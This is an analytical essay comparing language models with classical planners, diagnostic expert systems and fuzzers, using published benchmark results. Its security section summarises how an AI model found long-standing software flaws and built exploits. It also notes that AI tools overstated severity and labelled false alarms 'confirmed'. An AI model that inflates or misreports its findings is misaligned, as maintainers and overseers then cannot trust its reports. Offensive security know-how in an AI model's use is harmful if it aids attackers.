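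For a while, results kept supporting Kambhampati's view that LLMs can't plan. His group's benchmark, PlanBench, has Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks, yet *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported surprisingly slow progress on it since GPT-3. *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models suggest plans and knowledge while separate, reliable programs check them. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from older planning competitions. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, each solved 63.4%.

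### Frontier models on the 2023 competition domains

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) reported different results from earlier work in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since extended to newer models. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that no model could have seen the answers. The domains include Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, lifts, delivery trucks and planetary rovers. Some tasks were very large, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

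Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The classical planners were LAMA, a standard planner in such studies, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. A program called VAL checked the models' plans step by step, and a task counted as solved only if every action was legal and the plan reached the goal.

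| System | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Obfuscated tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small for a single run, and the gap varied widely between domains. Gemini solved many more tasks in Childsnack, which is about making and serving sandwiches (44 to 23), and in Spanner (45 to 30). In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor collecting single-use spanners to tighten nuts at the end. Once the worker has left too many spanners behind, the task can't be solved, and a planner can waste a lot of time searching from that point, whereas a model only has to work out once that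 the worker should pick up enough spanners on the way.

The planners did better in domains where no single strategy works for every problem. Scorpion Maidu won 22 to 15 in Sokoban and 31 to 16 in Rovers. The models therefore seem to do well partly because they find a strategy for a whole domain, which general-purpose planners don't look for. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from scratch.

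The obfuscated scores show how much each model depended on familiar words. GPT-4.1 solved none of the obfuscated tasks, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer than it had with the original names, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Newer models generally lost less, though Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a slightly smaller percentage than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer chains of thought on the obfuscated tasks, as one would expect if it had to work out from the rules what the names would otherwise have suggested.

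A model may recognise a famous puzzle from its structure despite obfuscation. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently identified four of the disguised domains, including Sokoban and Blocksworld. But under obfuscation it lost 7 of its 104 solved tasks in those four domains and 7 of 141 in the four it never named, so recognition can't explain much of its score. The model might have recognised a domain without saying so, especially as *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's public interface supplies only summaries of the model's reasoning.

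Kambhampati's claim that models can't produce executable plans on their own was a fair reading of the evidence in 2023, but it is now false. He may still be partly right about retrieval, because the models probably did learn the unstack-everything strategy from their training text. But "approximate retrieval" is a poor description of how they apply it to a new problem, which requires tracking where every block is. A single illegal move invalidates the whole plan, and several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps.

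### Long plans, cost and guarantees

Bohnet's team at Google DeepMind tested how well Gemini 3 Pro handles increasingly long plans. The model had to dig certain blocks out of towers and stack them. The team arranged the blocks so that the shortest plan takes two steps for every block in the way, plus two for every block added to the new tower. In one problem, seven blocks covered one target and three covered the other, so the shortest plan took 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 steps.

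When the team increased the number of target blocks, LAMA began to fail at about 25, while Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100. Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per step regardless of plan length, which suggests that it worked through the steps one at a time. It still did well when the team rewrote the blocks as an abstract graph, although it began to fail earlier.

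These results make the model look somewhat stronger than it is. The planners had only 60 seconds, against 30 minutes in the competition study, and a short program written for the task could have solved every problem with the formula's method. Gemini also solved only about 58% of the problems in this series. Bohnet and colleagues report that it solved 21% optimally, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that its successful plans were always the shortest possible. When they put two target blocks in each tower, so that the model could no longer treat the towers separately, only 10% of its plans were optimal.

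Length also causes trouble in domains with simple solution methods. In the competition study, all three planners solved all 45 lift tasks, some with hundreds of passengers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. Its reasoning sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. Language models also don't handle every kind of planning equally well. On the easy level of *MindTopo* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 82% on planning tasks, while people scored nearly 100%.

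Classical planners need far less computing power and memory. They ran on one processor core and often finished in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. The planners also return only valid plans. This advantage matters less when a PDDL description exists, because VAL can reject a model's bad plans with almost no computation.

Checking a plan doesn't help when the goal is impossible. Some planners can prove that it is, but language models have tended to produce a plan anyway. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) found that four models recognised impossible tasks in only 8.9% of trials. The study deliberately used older models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. But the paper also cites a result of 27% for o1-preview, an early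 reasoning model, on impossible Blocksworld problems.

### What a model adds to a formal problem

When a PDDL description already exists, a classical planner can do the same job as a language model more reliably and with less computation. The language model did outperform the planners in Childsnack and Spanner, but the planners would solve some of the tasks they missed if given more computing time, and engineers could write a special-purpose solver for either domain. If the test is whether older tools could catch up, the language model's planning looks more like a rival method than a new ability.

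A model can contribute more by improving the planner. Heuristics that work for any domain are often weak, and experts have usually had to design strong ones for each domain. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to write domain-specific heuristics as Python programs. For each domain, a model wrote 25 candidates, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most practice tasks. With DeepSeek-R1's heuristics, a slow planner built for teaching solved 373 of 720 test tasks, compared with 243 using a standard general heuristic. All the experiments cost about $7 in model fees. The plans were always valid, because a bad heuristic can only slow the search down.

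Finding a lowest-cost plan is harder. The usual method, A* search, always explores the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. It guarantees a lowest-cost plan if the heuristic that makes the estimate is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates. No number of test cases can establish admissibility, because it has to hold in every state of every task, including tasks far larger than the examples.

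In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write both a heuristic and a proof that it is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the length of the shortest plan. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof. For lift problems, the model's heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger on board, and one for each floor, besides the current one, where the lift must stop. Suppose the lift is at floor 1, one passenger wants to go from 3 to 5, and another from 5 to 3. The heuristic's estimate is 6 actions, 4 for the passengers and 2 for the stops. The shortest plan takes 7, because the lift has to visit one floor twice.

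The model produced a checked proof for all 13 domains, at an average of 70 minutes and $17.30 each. With the model's heuristics, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks in five minutes each, while Scorpion, the leading optimal planner, solved 221. Most of that lead came from one domain, Spanner, and Scorpion did better in four of the ten domains. But LeanPlan also led by 67 to 51 on 270 tasks from three previously unpublished domains, so the model can't have just remembered good heuristics for them. The proofs rest on stated assumptions about each domain, and checking these exposed an error in the competition's files, which marked a floor tile as clear while a robot stood on it.

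This is close to the arrangement Kambhampati recommended, in which a reliable program checks what a model proposes. But the model's role here is more demanding than "approximate retrieval" suggests. It supplies an insight about the domain and a general argument that the insight is sound, both of which until recently had to come from an expert.

### Writing the formal description

All these comparisons begin after someone has translated the problem into PDDL, a step a classical planner can't do itself. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) justifies having a model write the PDDL and a planner solve it on the grounds that interpreting the language and solving the problem are separate difficulties.

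Models are already good at the easier parts of the translation. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. Each model translated more than 92% correctly, and the best reached 96%. But a goal is usually only a small part of a PDDL description.

*PDDLCoder* (2026) describes an agent that translates plain-language problems into PDDL for a planner to solve. The agent succeeded on 89.6% of problems, while four earlier methods succeeded on between 35% and 75%. With the model used for the main comparison, the two earlier methods that had the model plan directly beat the two that had it write PDDL. Translating a problem into PDDL therefore helps only if the model does it well enough.

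Problem size is another difficulty. A sentence about a hundred connected rooms with a ball in each can require hundreds of separate facts in PDDL. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) argues that earlier tests overstated models' robustness because they used small problems whose descriptions matched the PDDL almost line by line. Performance fell when short descriptions expanded into large problems, but improved when the model wrote a program to generate the facts instead of listing them itself.

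Turning an English description into a formal problem is the clearest case for a new ability in planning. A language model with a classical planner attached solves most of these problems from the English description, whereas the planner alone would solve none of them, even with a thousand times more computing power.

The guarantees don't cover the translation into a formal description, however. VAL and Lean check whether a plan fits that description, but not whether the description matches what the user wanted. If a model leaves out the rule that a van holds only ten parcels, the planner may find an optimal plan that loads twelve, and VAL will accept it. Someone who reads PDDL could spot the missing rule, but users who need a model to write the PDDL usually can't, and may not discover the error until they load the van.

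## Medical diagnosis: language models against an expert system

Diagnosis allows the same kind of comparison as planning, because diagnostic programs have existed for decades and a person usually has to prepare their input. But a diagnosis is much harder to check than a plan. A short program can test a plan in seconds, while a doctor may need a biopsy, months of follow-up or an autopsy to find out whether a diagnosis was right.

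### How DXplain ranks diseases

A laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital developed the expert system DXplain in the 1980s. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. DXplain compares the patient with profiles of more than 2,680 diseases, rather than chaining rules as MYCIN did. Its vocabulary has over 6,100 findings from the patient's history, the physical examination and laboratory tests. Hundreds of thousands of data points link findings to diseases, and a finding can count for or against a disease. The user picks the patient's findings from the vocabulary, and the program returns a ranked list of diseases that could explain them.

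Suppose a patient has chest pain, the pain has lasted three weeks, and blood pressure differs between the two arms. A simplified program might score two diseases like this:

| | Angina | Aortic dissection |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | +4 | +4 |
| Different blood pressure in each arm | 0 | +5 |
| Three weeks of pain | +1 | −6 |
| How common the disease is | +2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 3 |

These weights are invented, and the example adds them up instead of using DXplain's own method, which its makers call "quasiprobabilistic". Angina, which is pain from narrowed heart arteries, gets a bonus because DXplain favours common diseases when the findings support many diseases about equally. Aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, loses because three weeks of pain takes off 6 points. If it took off only 1 point, aortic dissection would win by 8 to 7.

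In a real case, DXplain left aortic dissection out of its top 25 diagnoses because its profile of the disease counted a three-week history too heavily against it. Its makers could trace the error to one weight, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

### DXplain against GPT-4 and Gemini

Feldman's team compared the expert system DXplain, which their own laboratory built, with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases. Three academic medical centres had developed the cases from real patients, whose diagnoses rested on definitive tests, follow-up or autopsy. The laboratory had held the cases for over 20 years and found no sign that anyone had published them, so the models had probably not trained on them.

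DXplain can't read a case history, so six doctors from outside its team marked the findings in the text, with three doctors reading each case. Two members of the DXplain team, who did not know the diagnoses, kept the findings that at least two doctors had marked and translated them into the program's vocabulary. The researchers gave the language models the original text and asked them to list at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood.

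Without laboratory results, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in its top 25 in 20 of the 36 cases (56%), GPT-4 in 15 (42%) and Gemini in 14 (39%). With laboratory results, these figures rose to 26 (72%), 23 (64%) and 21 (58%). DXplain put the correct diagnosis in its top five in 14 cases, GPT-4 in 13 and Gemini in 8.

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was DXplain's lead over Gemini without laboratory results, with a P value of 0.08. Two equally good tools would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. DXplain did better on these cases, but 36 are too few to show that it is the better tool. The systems also missed different cases. Nine diagnoses never appeared in DXplain's top 25, and at least one of the language models listed six of them.

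The preparation that DXplain needed was closer to clerical work than to diagnosis, though it still took a trained person. Doctors had to mark which findings were present in each case, and in a sample of the cases, all three doctors marked 91% of them. They agreed much less on which findings were relevant to the diagnosis. Half of the findings that anyone considered relevant had the support of only one doctor, so choosing them took judgement. But DXplain didn't need that choice, since with laboratory results included, it found 26 diagnoses when given every finding and 23 when given only the relevant ones. Feldman and colleagues report preliminary work suggesting that a language model can do the preparation reliably.

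The language models in this comparison date from early 2024. A later OpenAI model, o1-preview, gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6% of 70 published cases, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. An improvement of that size would more than erase DXplain's three-case lead, but only rerunning the comparison with a newer model could confirm this.

In a larger study, the older kind of tool won more clearly. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with Exomiser, a program that matches a patient's coded findings to known diseases, on 5,213 published cases of rare genetic disease. Exomiser ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35.5% of cases, and o1-preview, the best of the models, did so in 23.6%. Exomiser ranked it in the top ten in 58.5% of cases and o1-preview in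 36.8%. The format suited Exomiser, because the models received about 16 findings per case, which experts had already extracted and coded, instead of the doctors' account. Even so, a matching program with a good catalogue can beat a reasoning model when someone has already encoded the case.

A language model can also use such programs. Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe DeepRare in *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026). Its language models use more than 40 specialised tools and sources. On 168 cases that combined several kinds of data, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 69.1%, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser.

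The tools are competitive with each other when judged only on how they rank diagnoses. DXplain's knowledge base already contained all 36 diagnoses. More work on its profiles would fix some of its misses, but more computing power would not enable it to read a case history.

### Reasoning models against doctors

The strongest evidence on reasoning models comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026). They first tested the reasoning model o1-preview on 143 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert works through a hard case for colleagues. Researchers have tested diagnostic programs on these conferences since the 1950s. o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%.

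Because the journal publishes these cases, the model may have been trained on the answers. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, but the difference was not significant. Memorisation therefore probably does not explain most of the score, though only about a quarter of the cases were late enough to test this. Cases that nobody has put online give better protection against memorisation. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* used 67 such cases with digestive symptoms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, named 76.1% of the diagnoses that the researchers considered instructive, while gastroenterologists who could use search engines and other traditional resources named 45.5%.

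Published cases have another weakness. A doctor who writes up a case for teaching tends to keep the details that matter and drop the rest, so some of the diagnostic work is done before the model starts. Brodeur's team therefore also took 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital and used the unedited text of their records. OpenAI's o1 and two senior doctors each listed possible diagnoses at three stages of care. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and they could seldom guess. The table gives the share of patients for whom each list had the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

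| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right or nearly right for 51 patients and the two doctors for 42 and 38. This is a substantial lead on messy text, but it comes from one hospital and two doctors, and the graders gave matching scores only 54% of the time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong. The doctors also gave second opinions from text, without seeing the patients. Emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment now. In a separate test on teaching cases, o1-preview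 was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that should not be missed.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They gave 21 models 29 cases from a medical manual, one stage at a time. The models usually got the final diagnosis right but often failed more than 80% of the questions that asked for a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers concluded that models settle on a single answer too early.

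The scoring alone could produce most of that failure rate. An answer passed only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a model judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only about 20% of the time. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, and no doctors answered the same questions. Both studies found that models do worse with less information, but Brodeur's team found that doctors' performance drops even more.

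*Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* (Bektaş Aksoy, Günaydın and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 on 120 consecutive patients with respiratory complaints at a Turkish hospital. The model received a structured form and any chest X-ray for each patient and gave one diagnosis. It matched the reference diagnosis, on which at least two of three specialists had agreed from the same material, in 78 cases (65%). The lung specialist who examined the patients matched it in 109 cases (91%). The model missed all three lung cancers and diagnosed lung cancer in one patient whose reference diagnosis was different. Three cancers are very few, and the specialists could have agreed on a wrong diagnosis. But most of these patients had common conditions such as asthma, so success on famous diagnostic puzzles may not carry over to routine work.

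Giving doctors a model has also helped less than one would expect from the model's own scores. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Brodeur and colleagues give the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Evidently the doctors didn't follow much of the model's advice, or didn't ask in a way that drew it out.

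### Asking for the next test

A doctor usually starts with a patient's complaint and has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes a test of this using 304 of the journal's conference cases. The doctor or AI system sees a short summary and must request all other findings from a separate model. Microsoft's system for this task, MAI-DxO, has a language model simulate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose tests.

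Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) report in *AI vs doctors* that MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%. They object that the doctors could not use textbooks or consult colleagues, which they could do at work. In later results, the system's lead is smaller but still large. *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (Fox News, 2026) gives its accuracy as 83%, and *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes it as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The later study has passed peer review, and the system also chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026).

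Models don't always choose so economically. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of 200 cases in which language models recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as the doctors' choices. MAI-DxO's designers had a reason to limit its spending, because its benchmark counts the cost of every test.

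MYCIN could already ask for more information, and DXplain shows which further findings would support a diagnosis. But MYCIN could ask only about facts in its rules, and DXplain accepts only findings in its vocabulary. A language model can ask about anything and use an answer in ordinary words. This is formulation, which in medicine includes deciding what to find out. The models still depend on somebody to examine the patient and write down the findings.

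### Whether the explanations are accurate

DXplain can explain why any disease is on its list by showing the findings that support it. Those findings also determine the ranking, so the explanation reflects how the program reached its answer, even when it gives a finding the wrong weight.

Language models write much fuller explanations, and doctors rate them highly. Brodeur's team had two doctors grade 80 of o1-preview's written answers to teaching cases on a ten-point scale for clinical reasoning. The model got full marks on 78, while senior doctors had got full marks on 28 of 80. The scale measures how well someone documents their reasoning, so doctors' shorter notes may explain part of the gap. A convincing explanation can also be wrong. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), doctors judged whether a discussion of possible diagnoses was written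 by a doctor or by a system called Dr. CaBot, and they were wrong in 46 of 62 trials.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored both the diagnoses and the explanations that ten models gave for real hospital patients. Across 3,033 answers, the two scores were always less than 3 points apart. Explanations were scored by how well they matched an expert panel's reasoning and cited the patient's data, so the result suggests that when the diagnosis is right, the stated reasons usually fit the patient. The researchers also concluded that the result rules out superficial pattern matching. This goes too far, because a model could find the right disease by association, then give the standard reasons for it, and score well on both.

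Zhao and colleagues also report 95.4% agreement for DeepRare's reasoning. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), this figure comes from ten specialists who checked the accuracy of the system's references in 180 cases. It doesn't measure whether the diagnoses were right, because a correct reference can still support a wrong diagnosis.

An explanation would be most useful if it showed the doctor when the model was likely to be wrong. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a patient-facing model in a primary care clinic and found no such sign in the model's reasoning. The model's confidence rose as the conversation went on but was unrelated to the accuracy of its diagnosis. The researchers concluded that giving doctors the model's reasoning was unlikely to improve their diagnoses, and noted that doctors' own confidence is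 no better a guide to accuracy.

The explanations are therefore mostly medically accurate when the diagnosis is right, but they do not reliably show how the model reached it. A doctor can catch an invented symptom by checking each stated finding against the patient's notes, but this check may not reveal a disease that the model never considered.

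## Finding software flaws: language models against fuzzers

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, for example to crash a computer or read someone else's data. Many vulnerabilities are much easier to confirm than a diagnosis. If someone claims that a file crashes a video player, anyone can open the file and see. For decades, programmers have also had automatic tools for finding these mistakes.

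### Fuzzers and static analysers

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of inputs and watches for crashes. It usually starts with valid samples, such as real video files, and mutates them by flipping bits, deleting pieces or copying one piece over another. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input runs. They keep inputs that reach new code and mutate those further, so the search gradually goes deeper into the program. Engineers often add a checker such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't, because many of these errors would otherwise go unnoticed.

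Fuzzing works well. Google (2014) describes more than two years of fuzzing FFmpeg, a free library that many programs use to play and convert video. The company started with about 500 processor cores and later used 2,000, and FFmpeg's developers made more than a thousand fixes as a result.

A static analyser examines code without running it and looks for patterns that often cause trouble, such as a user's text ending up inside a database command, where a malicious user could add commands of their own. A match can be a false alarm. Suppose a program makes a list of the word "safe", the user's text and the word "moresafe", deletes the first item, then puts the second remaining item into a database command. That item is "moresafe", so the user's text never reaches the database, but an analyser that only checks whether user text goes into the list will still report a flaw.

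Language models can make the same mistake. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, tried this example on more than 25 models. Every Anthropic model he tested up to Claude Opus 4.5 got it wrong, while a small open model from OpenAI got it right.

### A condition that random inputs miss

A theatre's booking program might keep a table that records which booking holds each seat. An entry can be any number from 0 to 65,535, and the programmer uses 65,535 to mean "no booking". Each row ends with a dummy entry that is always set to 65,535. The program numbers bookings from 0 as it reads them from a file. For each seat, it checks whether the next entry has the same booking number and, if so, updates both seats together. If booking number 65,535 holds the last seat in a row, it will match the dummy entry, and the program will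 try to update a seat that doesn't exist.

A fuzzer that starts with real files of about 200 bookings will run the faulty comparison on every seat in every test and get the right answer each time. To make the comparison fail, the fuzzer has to build a valid file with at least 65,536 bookings. A file with 300 bookings runs the same code as one with 200, so the fuzzer doesn't keep it to build on. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, roughly tracks how often each step runs, but it treats all counts of 128 or more as the same.

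Someone reading the code can see the problem by knowing only that 65,535 means "no booking" and that nothing limits the number of bookings. A static analyser could flag that the booking counter can grow larger than a table entry can hold. But such mismatches are usually harmless, and the warning could easily be one of thousands.

### What Anthropic reported in April 2026

FFmpeg had a very similar mistake in its code for H.264, a common video format. The code used a certain number to mean "no owner", but a real piece of the picture could have the same number if a single frame had far more pieces than normal. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic's model found the mistake. It dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, so it was there during Google's fuzzing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*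 (2026), automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. An attacker would have struggled to do more than crash the program, so the flaw wasn't critical.

The researchers put each program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave Mythos Preview a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report. Before the search, the model rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. To spread the search out, the researchers assigned different files to separate copies of the model, starting with the highest rated. A final copy checked each report and filtered out trivial problems.

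The oldest flaw described had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The faulty code keeps track of which data has arrived over a network. The data is numbered, and the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The code determines which of two numbers comes first by going the shorter way round. This method fails when the numbers are on opposite sides of the clock, and a missing check elsewhere let such numbers in. Two conditions that look contradictory could then both be true, and the computer crashed.

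The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen findings besides the old flaw. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos Preview with earlier models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software. They ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two mildest levels and reached the top level, complete control of what the program does next, on ten targets. In another test, the models tried to turn known flaws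 in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find software flaws, and they attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, this is a good example of generality, because one model acquired the skill without anyone building a tool for it. But the model's training text probably contained a lot of writing about vulnerabilities, and Anthropic certainly trained it to program, which is a closely related skill.

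### How many of the findings are real

A list of successes doesn't show how often the model was wrong. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and David Lie raised this objection in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published in Schneier on Security ten days after the announcement. Anthropic had reported that expert reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model for 89% of 198 reports. Schneier and Lie called this impressive but incomplete, because if the model also raised thousands of false alarms, skilled people would still have to sort through them.

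This objection is much weaker for memory errors, because AddressSanitizer can confirm whether the error happens. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. But people still have to decide whether a confirmed error matters.

The best-known dispute is over curl, a data transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos ran it on curl's code and sent the project a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, and his security team spent several hours on the findings and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug.

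Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". But he also wrote that AI tools in general are significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional analyser. Other AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so many of the easier bugs were gone before Mythos searched the code.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and following the advice in the last report would have created the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. The project had recently raised its standard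 for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the second figure somewhat.

Anthropic has since published much of what Schneier and Lie asked for. In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% valid and confirmed the high or critical rating for 62.4% of the 1,752. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate findings from its models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376, about 17%, and judged 94.2% of those valid.

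The 94.2% rate may not hold for the findings nobody has reviewed, because the firms prioritise the ones that look most serious. It also depends on a generous definition of "valid". Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Many of curl's "ordinary bugs" might also count as valid under that definition, which would explain how Anthropic's high rate and Stenberg's low one can both be right.

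Claude's severity ratings are a clearer problem. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same findings that way. Garrity also questioned the validity rate because Anthropic's public ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. These counts are weaker evidence, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits its details and creates a new entry.

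By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 of the flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for only 629. In June, when almost none had patches, Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. Anthropic's explanation is that people take much longer to check and repair flaws than a model takes to find them. That is plausible, given that curl's large and experienced team still had eleven of the November bugs to deal with when Stenberg wrote about them.

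### Whether smaller models find the same flaws

Fort argued that much of the credit belongs to the system around the model. He took the functions containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave them to eight small or cheap models. One flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, let the program copy too much data into a fixed space. All eight models found it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The other flaw, in OpenBSD, was much harder to find. One model worked out the whole problem, while another classified the code as secure.

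Fort acknowledged that giving a model the right function removes most of the search. Finding the flaw is also less impressive if the model would have reported one even in sound code. When Fort later gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three reported a vulnerability in all three runs, and only one was right every time.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which also sells security tools, gave five models more code to search: the whole file containing each flaw, with eight runs per model. None of the 40 runs on the OpenBSD file gave a complete and correct account of the flaw. When given only the relevant FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised the problem in all eight runs. This supports Anthropic's claim that finding the flaws was difficult, although Semgrep did not test Mythos in the same way.

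AISLE then built a simple scanner that searches code without anyone choosing which function to check. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, even with the smallest model. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes a separate test on about 50 files, in which a small model could find the flaw on a second run but listed it among many false positives. A better system can therefore make up for part of a model's weakness, but someone still has to separate real flaws from false positives.

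The curl project also provides evidence for Fort's view. In late August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had no findings left to report. Fort (2026) says in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE's system then produced 29 reports, and that curl's team accepted six of them as low-severity vulnerabilities. This is a company's account of its own success, but curl's maintainers judged the findings. The six vulnerabilities show that code can still have flaws when a frontier model finds nothing more to report.

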